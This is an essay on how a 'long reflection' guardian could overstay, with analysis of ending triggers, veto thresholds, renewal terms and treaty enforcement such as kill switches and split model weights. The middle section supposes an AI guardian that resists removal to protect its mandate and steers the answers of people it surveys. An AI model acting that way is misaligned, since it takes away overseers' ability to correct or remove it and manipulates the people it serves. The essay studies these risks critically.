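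Their main argument is about what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it won't act on it, or will avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up with the same one. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition.

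Many people may not want to act at all on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would spend the money differently.

This is only armchair reasoning, as any argument about people thousands of years from now has to be. Finnveden and colleagues think all institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might end up behaving in much the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. People who disagree about the best future might still agree on which futures to rule out.

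If they are right, though, a guardian that had to wait for full convergence could never properly stop. It would have to choose how much disagreement to overlook, which would give it wide discretion over when to end the reflection. Or it could press people to agree. Some decades later, the resulting agreement would look like convergence in a survey, as agreement among Mormons would.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a future that fits ordinary ideas of a good life, while a minority want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. It is also much easier to observe that people have signed an agreement than that they have changed their minds.

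But the result of any bargain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the reflection continues, those who like it have less reason to make concessions. The date matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who are easy to satisfy now may want much more once they are very rich. A guardian that chose when the bargaining took place would therefore influence who got what. They also worry that a group could extort concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible.

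### How a guardian shapes the views it measures

A guardian of the long reflection would influence the opinions it was waiting on, much as the Kuomintang trained the people whose readiness it judged. The guardian's influence would go further, because ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and almost everyone whose views it counted would have grown up in schools that it ran or at least permitted.

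The guardian would also have respectable reasons to control information. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the possibility of ideas so catchy that people who merely consider them are likely to adopt them, and are then discouraged from changing their minds again. A guardian could reasonably want to suppress such ideas, but it would have to decide which ideas spread because they were catchy and which because they were right, and an argument for ending the reflection might look like either.

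*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes subtler methods. An artificial agent that learns its values by asking people questions, and prefers to learn some values over others, could steer the answers without lying. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use ambiguous words and leading questions. An official who designs a survey on moral agreement could do all of these things, some of them without noticing.

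The most powerful tool may be the list of participants. A long reflection would need a rule on whether to count children, people who had altered their own minds, and digital minds. Suppose ten billion people take part, six billion of them share one view, and the guardian will declare convergence when 80 percent agree.

| What the guardian does | Share holding the majority view |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
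| Admits ten billion digital minds that hold the majority view | 80% |
| Excludes three quarters of the dissenters for not reflecting properly | 86% |

Either decision would produce "convergence" without changing anyone's mind. A guardian that wanted to continue could instead reduce the level of agreement. If nine billion of the ten billion agreed, admitting five billion newcomers who disagreed would cut the share who agreed from 90 percent to 60 percent. Each of these decisions could also be correct. Excluding digital minds that really had moral views would be a serious wrong, so fixing the list of participants at the start would not be a safe solution.

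### Ord's smaller guardian

The long reflection is supposed to prevent irreversible change, which Hanson argues would take far more power than its supporters realise. Many small choices in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Stopping all such change for centuries would require much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government", and a body that strong would have no outside judge.

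Ord doesn't want a guardian like that. In *The Precipice* he warns that a single point of control over the world could lead to global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. He guesses that humanity could better achieve security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He also says that humanity should be confident of the broad shape of its aims before each bold step that might be irreversible. On this reading, people could decide on each step separately, without anyone having to declare all of ethics settled.

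Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, avoids the term "long reflection" for a related reason. He doubts that reflection is "a distinct phase", since it might continue into the deep future as new and perhaps local questions come up. If so, there is no verdict to give, and the argument about a late verdict fails.

A small guardian may be too weak to protect the reflection. A treaty body that only inspected weapons could not stop a rich group from sending ships to other stars, or a whole culture from drifting into habits that nobody could later undo. If the body had the power to ban settlement, somebody would have to decide when to lift the ban, and the argument would apply to that decision too. It would apply less strongly, because a ban on launching ships leaves elections, courts and newspapers in place, and these could all put pressure on the people who enforce it.

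MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia" (Forethought's *Viatopia*, 2026), a good intermediate state from which society can reach an excellent future. His provisional list of its features includes keeping many futures open, letting better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. That stability would also benefit a guardian that stayed too long.

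### Who could block the ending

Even a guardian that wanted to stop might be unable to, depending on the rule for ending the reflection. Hanson points out that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal and the regime might continue forever. For example, if the rule required 95 percent agreement among ten billion people, just over 500 million could prolong the reflection for everyone. The office of Bosnia's High Representative has stayed open in much the same way.

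One remedy is to reverse the rule, so that the reflection lapses unless nearly everyone votes to renew it. This works for an emergency because a country can return to its ordinary laws and declare a new emergency if ending the last one was a mistake. But a small group that ended the reflection could send out ships that nobody could call back. A defender can therefore argue that the reflection needs a high bar for ending, and that the vetoes are worth accepting because they prevent a hasty majority from settling everyone's future.

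Aldred suggests that designers learn from how founders created institutions such as the US Constitution, the United Nations and several treaties. One of these, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, with good reason, since a lapse could have been dangerous. The members of a long reflection would probably also have good reasons to extend their own institution.

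### A guardian that doesn't want the job

An AI system might seem a better guardian than a committee of people, because its designers could build it to follow its mandate without wanting power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once AI can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, an institution built from AI systems could preserve a detailed set of values. It could pursue those values until somebody stopped it or the values themselves implied that it should stop. They think it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers gave it enough strength to defend itself. They are discussing what would be feasible rather than what is likely, and they assume that people first learn to make AI systems reliably adopt the intended goals.

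The proposed method depends largely on copying. The institution would store its values in many places and use digital error correction, as computers already do. It could also preserve whole minds and ask them how to apply an old rule to a new situation. If an AI system's values might have shifted with experience, the institution could start a copy from the system's original state and ask that copy instead.

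It could also have many systems vote. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of drifting, independently of the others. The chance that most of them drift is 2.8 percent with three systems and about 0.03 percent with eleven. But voting would not correct a mistake that every system shares, such as a badly drafted ending clause.

The same technology could therefore preserve either an ending clause or the regime itself. If the founders wrote that the reflection ends when two thirds of adults vote to end it, the institution could still be following that rule after 100,000 years. If they wrote that it ends when humanity has converged, the institution would keep applying the founders' understanding of "converged". People who had thought about ethics for 9,000 years might have a much better understanding, but the technology could keep it from having any effect.

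Finnveden and colleagues see this danger. They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The institution would still have to recognise real reflection. They list thoughts that show doubt about the institution's original principles among the warning signs its safeguards might look for. An AI guardian that began to suspect the reflection had gone on long enough might have such thoughts. Its safeguards could then mistake a correct judgement for a malfunction and reset the guardian.

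An AI system could also hold on to power without wanting it for its own sake. If its mandate is to protect the reflection, and the reflection is safer with a guardian, it has a reason to stay and to resist removal. Its mandate might also give it a reason to shape people's answers. Armstrong thinks design can solve that last problem, and gives the example of an "indifferent" agent that gains nothing from steering the values it learns. A guardian built this way would be better than most human candidates, but it would still have to decide how sure to be before it stopped, and the enormous stakes would be a reason to wait.

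### Deliberators who announce that they have finished

Some philosophers and AI researchers have imagined a reflection with no separate guardian, in which the people doing the thinking report when they are done. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) gave an early and unusually precise version. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI system a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out. In Christiano's version, the process starts with a detailed model of a human mind in an imaginary environment with practically unlimited computing power. The modelled person thinks for as long as they like, builds whatever help they need and eventually produces an answer. The AI system acts on its best estimate of what that answer would be. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate way to control AI, but he thought it was the first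 precisely specified goal that was "not terrible".

Readers soon asked whether the imaginary person would ever finish. In the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, one critic compared the set-up to kidnapping someone and locking them in a box with a moral question, and expected resentment and mental illness. Christiano replied that with so much computing power, the person would start by creating things like an extremely pleasant place to work and a community. That addresses the resentment, but it also gives the person a very good reason to stay. The critic answered that there would be "tremendous incentives to procrastinate indefinitely", and had also noted that if finishing meant the end of the simulation, the person might think mostly about their own death.

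Delay would matter less here than in a real long reflection. Nobody would have to wait through a million years of imaginary thought, because the AI system only has to predict the answer. But if the person never answers, there is nothing to predict. Christiano also accepted that the person's values might change during the reflection, since someone who realises that they are hypothetical may start to care more about hypothetical people.

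In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper difficulty while examining the theory that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. Suppose the ideal is ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. He can always imagine a better process that might catch the last one's mistakes, and he compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

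The deliberators' approval of their own process doesn't help much. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also endorse the brainwashing as the moment they saw the light. For the same reason, a unanimous announcement that the reflection had succeeded would be weak evidence that it had.

Carlsmith discusses imaginary processes that would define what is valuable, and says choosing a good enough process with limited resources is a separate problem. He also thinks partial agreement among your idealised selves could be useful. If hardly any of them want to spend their lives eating bricks, you can safely rule that out. But he concludes that at some point people have to choose their values instead of waiting to discover them.

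If Carlsmith is right that when to stop reflecting is partly a choice, the case for letting a guardian judge when its own task is done becomes weaker. The guardian may know more than anyone else about what people have come to believe, as Vermeule's defence of interested judges would suggest, but that knowledge can't settle the choice, and the guardian has no special claim to choose for everybody else. Its knowledge counts for more if there are moral facts to discover.

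### How a long reflection would differ from past regimes

The historical cases are a poor guide to a long reflection, and the differences don't all point the same way.

| Difference from past regimes | Risk of a late ending |
|---|---|
| People would be rich and safe, so a retiring guardian would have less to fear | Lower |
| Designers could test an AI guardian in many simulated situations before giving it power | Lower |
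| The guardian might only forbid a few projects and leave ordinary politics alone | Lower |
| Questioning accepted views would be a central activity, and people could question the guardian too | Lower |
| No rival state could defeat the guardian | Higher |
| Machines could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal has ended past regimes | Higher |
| The guardian might never age or die | Higher |
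| The task could take thousands of times longer than any emergency | Higher |

Many regimes in the historical record ended because of rival states or disloyal soldiers. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. The decemvirs and Pinochet both gave up power because they lacked military support. A world government with automated forces would face neither rival states nor disloyal soldiers.

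Death may matter less than it seems in a world that still has coups, wars and revolutions. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. In a world without those upheavals, ageing might be one of the few things that still removed rulers.

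Irreversibility makes the comparison harder still. Humanity might be unable to restart a reflection after ending it too soon. That risk justifies more patience than any historical emergency did, but it also gives a guardian a better excuse for delay than any past ruler had. Staying too long could also become irreversible. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that makes itself a little more stable each century as it grows surer of its values, until it would hardly ever change them. Its values might become fixed without anyone declaring the reflection over, and nobody could say when it should have ended.

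## Proposed triggers for ending a long reflection

Few people have proposed rules for ending a long reflection that don't rely on the guardian's own judgement. Most of the proposals are short online posts, and none is a full ending clause with a condition, a judge, a default and someone to enforce the result.

### Counting changed minds

An essay from the 2022 summer research programme of CHERI, a Swiss group concerned with existential risk, goes furthest by proposing a guarantee from the start that the reflection is temporary. The reasons are that, on some moral views, every delay in settling space is a huge loss, and that the author thinks people may well fail to agree on a moral view, or even to reach different views that can coexist.

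The simplest way to guarantee an end is to set a date, but the EA Forum lists lengths from centuries to a million years. A limit of 10,000 years would be a hundred times too long if a century was enough, and a hundred times too short if the task took a million years. The CHERI essay therefore adds a measure of how much people still change their minds in response to new information and each other's arguments. The reflection would continue as long as people kept changing their minds. The essay also proposes considering how much technological progress people still expect, and whether they have answered certain key questions, such as those about consciousness.

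Counting changed minds has an advantage over waiting for agreement, because people can stop changing their minds even if they never agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that moral views will ever converge broadly.

A rule could end the reflection when few people report changing their minds, but that could happen for different reasons. Suppose surveyors ask everyone the same twenty moral questions every ten years and count the people who have changed sides on at least one. The figure is 20 percent in the early centuries and much later falls to 2 percent, low enough to trigger the end of the reflection. Nine in ten people may have weighed every argument anyone can offer and settled on their answers, while the rest still change sides at the old rate. Or nine in ten may have become bored, stopped thinking about the questions, and begun repeating their previous answers. Or 20 percent may still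 change their minds, but nine in ten of those keep quiet about it out of fear.

Surveyors could try to tell these cases apart:

| What the surveyors do | Settled | Bored | Afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask openly | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ask in a way that hides each person's answer | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Pay a random sample to study the questions for a year, then ask openly | About 2% | Up to 20% | 2% |

Survey researchers already know how to hide individual answers. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "I changed my mind" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who says this means it. But if 20 percent have really changed their minds, 60 percent will say so, compared with 51 percent if only 2 percent have. Surveyors could also ask people to argue for the side they reject, and have that side's supporters grade the arguments. People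 who have weighed an argument should do better at this than people who are bored with it.

These tests would miss a more thorough kind of suppression, in which people never encounter the forbidden idea. Those people would truthfully report that they hadn't changed their minds, and a year of study wouldn't help if the guardian had chosen what they could read. The founders could set aside a few communities with their own schools and archives, and later check whether arguments that persuaded people there also persuaded people elsewhere. The guardian would then have to leave those communities alone for thousands of years.

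The reflection might also lower the figure by making people worse at thinking. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restricting material progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. One participant in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* points out that most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, so people seem well adapted to static societies. This suggests people might be happy in such a society, but it doesn't address Larks's worry about how well they would think.

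Even if everyone reported their views honestly, a rate of 2 percent per decade would give someone who lived for a thousand years about an 87 percent chance of changing sides at least once. The founders might therefore want a much lower threshold, but a lower threshold is easier to manipulate. If the reflection continues while more than 2 percent change their minds, just over 200 million people out of ten billion could prolong it by announcing a conversion every decade. Honest surveyors could also prolong it if they started to count smaller changes of view as major once large ones became rare, much as students in the dot experiment widened their definition of "blue".

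Under the CHERI essay's proposal, a reflection that ended without agreement would fall back on a settlement that everyone had accepted at the start. This might divide resources by a formula, or give control to whichever coalition won a vote under agreed rules. A group with 55 percent of the voters has little reason to compromise if the vote will give it everything, but if a formula gives it 55 percent of the galaxies, it might still do better by trading with the others.

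Either way, the founders would decide who gets a share before they had learned from the reflection who deserves one. South Africa's negotiators also fixed principles in advance, but a court certified the finished constitution three years later, when most of the people who had agreed to those principles were still around.

### Renewing by the month or the year

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes starting with a very short reflection rather than fixing its full length in advance. The country that leads in AI would pause its most advanced development for a month, which it could plausibly do without losing its lead. After that, its leaders may decide they need another month, and later perhaps several more.

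MacAskill suggests a similar approach for a world constitution. Once AI systems have reached human level and reliably do what people intend, the leading country would invite every other country to a convention, which would have a month to write the constitution. The delegates could adopt one that lasted only a year and then renegotiate it. The process could go on for thousands of years or finish within months. At each renewal, people would have new evidence and better AI advice than anyone has today.

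In the same post, MacAskill warns of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. After ten such terms it would have ruled for 10,230 years, about as long as he once suggested for the whole reflection. People would have had only ten occasions to stop in that time, compared with more than 10,000 under yearly renewals.

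In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts objected that increasingly long conventions look like a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. Watts added that it is less obvious why terms should keep getting longer for people who are reflecting than for a government that wants power, because their aims may change along the way while the government's motive stays the same.

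A reflection differs from an entrenched government in who must agree to the next term and what happens if they don't. An entrenched government can continue without anyone's agreement, while a convention's constitution expires unless its delegates agree again. An American president who renews an emergency by notice is closer to the entrenched government, and the Canadian government that lost its renewal vote in 2007 was closer to the convention. A convention can become an entrenched government if, between renewals, it gains control over the people who have to consent. One warning sign would be that the members most likely to refuse had fewer votes or less independent power at each renewal than at the one before.

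MacAskill doesn't say what would follow if the delegates failed to agree on a second constitution. If the existing arrangement then lapsed and countries could take whatever they could reach in space, the strongest country would do best, so it could demand concessions every year in return for its vote. Letting the arrangement lapse by default weakens an entrenched ruler, but it can strengthen a member who is happy to see it collapse.

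Frequent renewals also make an early ending likely. If each yearly renewal has a 99 percent chance of success, the arrangement has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. People who sincerely wanted a long reflection would therefore have a good reason to lengthen the terms, and their request would look the same as a power-seeker's. They could require a larger majority for a longer term, a variant of Ackerman's escalating majority, or forbid any term longer than a generation. The second rule would at least ensure that most adults got to vote on the arrangement they lived under.

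Another commenter warned that people who want fast AI development will also read MacAskill's argument, and may refuse even a one-month pause because they think it would lead to an indefinite one.

### A treaty with an interim clause

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty that sets a deadline for its own replacement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight other founding members would build it together and ban other large training runs without the project's approval.

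The treaty might create the body that oversees a long reflection, though it would not set up the reflection itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI improved fast enough afterwards. The project might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought therefore wants the project's governance to be explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it. People would design a world government better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

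Under the draft treaty, the members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The deadline would be 2035 if AGI arrived in 2030, and 2045 if it arrived in 2042. If people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides. The fixed date limits the damage a biased committee could do but doesn't prevent it. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the committee denied it until 2038, the deadline would move from 2035 to 2043, giving the interim government eight more years.

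The draft treaty doesn't settle who appoints the experts. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, but appointing the experts is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could then choose the committee alone.

The draft treaty doesn't state a default either. If talks on the definitive arrangements failed, the interim ones would probably continue, because somebody would have to run the project. The United States could keep them in place by itself, because amending the treaty takes two thirds of the votes and everyone else together has at most 48 percent.

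American control might be even greater. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the project's equity, but their shares would carry no votes. If they bought the full 23 percent, countries would hold the other 77 percent, and the United States' 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of the voting shares, just over two thirds. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a safeguard against this, which is that two thirds of the founding members must also agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

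Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), which the first members signed in 1964, required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and the United States then to call a conference within three months. The members aimed to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim ones would continue by default until the new ones took effect.

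The United States had little obvious reason to hurry. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country began with about 60 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the interim rules, and an American company managed the system. The negotiations took three conferences, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973, just over three years late. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and removed the company as manager.

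So the United States, the dominant member, let the interim arrangement end even though it benefited from the default. It had expected to lose some of its advantage, because it had agreed to renegotiate later in exchange for a quick and favourable first deal. It also still needed its partners. Its main purpose in the project was to win over other countries, and a global satellite system could not work without ground stations in them. By contrast, a project that had built superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

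The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* explains that the UN Charter also provided for a review, automatically putting a proposal for a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda in 1955. That year, calling the conference required only a simple majority of the Assembly, instead of the usual two thirds, and the votes of any seven members of the Security Council. American diplomats expected open opposition only from the Soviet bloc, though many other governments had reservations about the timing.

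The proposal for a conference to review the UN Charter came up on schedule, as the trigger required. The Assembly decided to hold the conference at a suitable time but never did. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* describes the promise as still unfulfilled. The promise was easy to postpone because it set no date, and the five permanent members could have vetoed any changes to the Charter anyway. Intelsat's members at least had to produce a report and hold a conference. A stronger clause would impose a consequence if the talks failed, for instance by cutting the largest member's votes every year after the deadline until it agreed to new terms.

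### Ninety percent to end or to continue

A threshold for agreement creates a veto, and the wording decides who gets it. Suppose ten billion people vote on whether to end the reflection:

| Rule | Share that can prolong the reflection | Share that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% must agree to end it | Just over 10% | 90% |
| A majority must agree to end it | 50% | Just over 50% |
| 90% must agree to continue it | 90% | Just over 10% |

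The first rule has Hanson's veto problem, while the third lets slightly more than a billion people end the reflection for everyone.

Repeated voting weakens even the first rule's protection against an early end, because a vote to continue holds only until the next vote, while a vote to end may be permanent. Suppose people vote every ten years, and each time there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a passing enthusiasm leads 90 percent of them to vote to end the reflection. Over 10,000 years, the chance of this happening at least once is 63 percent. If ending the reflection required two such votes in a row, and the enthusiasms were independent, the chance would be about 0.1 percent. Real enthusiasms can outlast a decade, so the founders might want to separate the two votes by a century.

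Thresholds also give groups a reason to grow. Forethought points out that populations could grow very quickly after AGI, through digital people or artificial wombs, and that one person, one vote would give the most power to whoever grew fastest. A blocking minority would be especially easy to build, since under either 90 percent rule a group of 500 million would only have to grow to about 1.06 billion if everyone else's numbers stayed the same. Forethought would instead fix each country's share of the votes, but concedes that fixed shares could become very disproportionate over time, and in a reflection lasting thousands of years they almost certainly would.

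### Dai and Ord on stopping too soon

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) worries more that humanity will stop reflecting too soon than that a guardian will stay in place. Dai thinks the name "long reflection" wrongly implies that people only need more time to think. In Dai's view, people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate, and driven by status more than they admit, and they badly overrate their own competence. In the discussion under the essay, Dai adds that humanity might "choose to end the process early out of collective overconfidence".

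If Dai is right, both kinds of trigger could fail at the same time. Overconfident people stop changing their minds, so the survey figure falls to 2 percent, and 90 percent of them may well vote to end the reflection.

Dai's evidence for overconfidence includes FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said he was making money to do good and went to prison for fraud. One commenter replied that FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives than a philosophical mistake. That seems right, but there are plenty of better examples in history of people who were certain about morality and turned out to be wrong.

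Ord's reply was largely sympathetic. He sees the self-correction as part of the long reflection rather than an alternative to it, though he isn't sure what it would mean for humans to be "bad at philosophy". He is more optimistic because moral thought has improved over three thousand years, often in very hard conditions. He argues that people should succeed if they remove the traps they could get stuck in and allow enough time, ideally thousands of years.

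Ord does not want a formal structure for the process, since past philosophical progress happened without one and a structure could itself become a trap. He would hold back only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and this limit addresses part of Larks's worry about stagnation. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

The argument depends on that expectation. If a culture slowly lost interest in moral questions, people might have centuries to react, but a vote to end the reflection takes a day. An informal reflection has no such vote, but somebody would still have to decide when the first ships could leave.

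Dai's ending condition is that people can "rightly justify reshaping the universe", but it doesn't specify who decides whether they can. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected that the answer was "never". Another suggested using the values of 2026 as a check, reasoning that if nearly everyone came to want something that people in 2026 would hate, some fanatical ideology had most likely taken over. The commenter acknowledged that an earlier civilisation with the same rule might have kept wives obedient to their husbands for ever.

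A society in a long reflection could instead record how often its moral agreements were later overturned. If 90 percent of people had agreed on a moral question several times before, and later generations had usually overturned the result, another such agreement would be weak grounds for doing anything irreversible. If these agreements had lasted for a thousand years under open criticism, the case for acting would be much stronger. This check on overconfidence doesn't rely on people's opinion of their own wisdom, although a society that had stopped thinking would also overturn few of its agreements.

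### Lifting a ban on superintelligence

The same problem has come up in AI policy. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. Ord and Dai both imagine their long process taking place before superintelligence, so a ban like this could start one.

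Both conditions are standards, and the ban continues by default. The signatories name no judge or enforcer, which is reasonable in a short public appeal, but a law would need to name both. Scientific consensus on safety should be easier to judge than moral convergence, since researchers can test their predictions on smaller systems. But if "broad consensus" meant 90 percent, just over a tenth of one profession could prolong the ban for everybody. Many of the relevant experts also work for AI companies, which would profit from lifting the ban.

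Buy-in is easier to measure, but the result depends on the question asked. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by TheZvi, reports polling by the statement's organisers in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Somebody would have to decide whether 64 percent in favour of lifting the ban counted as "strong" buy-in, and whether a survey in one country could represent people elsewhere.

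Requiring both conditions protects against some premature endings, because the experts and the public would both have to be overconfident. It also allows either group to block an ending.

### Who would make the guardian obey?

A trigger can end a guardian's right to rule, but somebody still has to act if the guardian stays.

| Proposal | Ending condition | Judge | Default | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
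| CHERI essay | A date, and few people changing their minds | Not specified | A settlement agreed at the start | Not specified |
| MacAskill's renewals | The end of a month or a year | The leading country, or the delegates | The pause lapses; unclear for the constitution | Not specified |
| Forethought's treaty | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | Experts on whether AGI has arrived | Not specified | Kill switches and divided access to the AI |
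| Dai's self-correction | People fit to reshape the universe | Not specified | Continues | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | The ban continues | Not specified |

Only Forethought proposes physical means of enforcement. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI, and divide them among the nine founding members. Unlocking them would take six members. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from taking over the project after AGI.

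The measures could also enforce a default. If the system stopped working every year unless six members unlocked it again, any four could end the arrangement by doing nothing, and nobody would have to remove the guardian by force. But anyone who copied the unlocked weights could evade the locks. The threat to switch the system off would also weaken as people came to depend on it, because if AI ran nearly the whole economy, a shutdown would cut off the members' own food and electricity.

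Forethought favours a coalition of governments over a single one as the guardian because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. But it also observes that a coalition would have more military power than a single country, could control the whole supply chain for computer chips, and would face fewer potential enemies. A wider coalition would therefore be harder for outsiders to remove from power. Enforcement would then depend on its members staying divided enough and strong enough to check one another, as Chile's commanders did in 1988.

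The timing of the trigger matters for the same reason. According to MacAskill, the point of no return may come well before anyone has the means to stay in power indefinitely. Forethought's treaty allows up to five years after AGI, and if AI progress sped up sharply, one member might gain a decisive advantage in much less time. Its partners would then have little leverage in the final negotiations. They would have far more if they settled the terms before AGI, when the United States still needed their chips and talent, but they would know far less about the world they were trying to govern.
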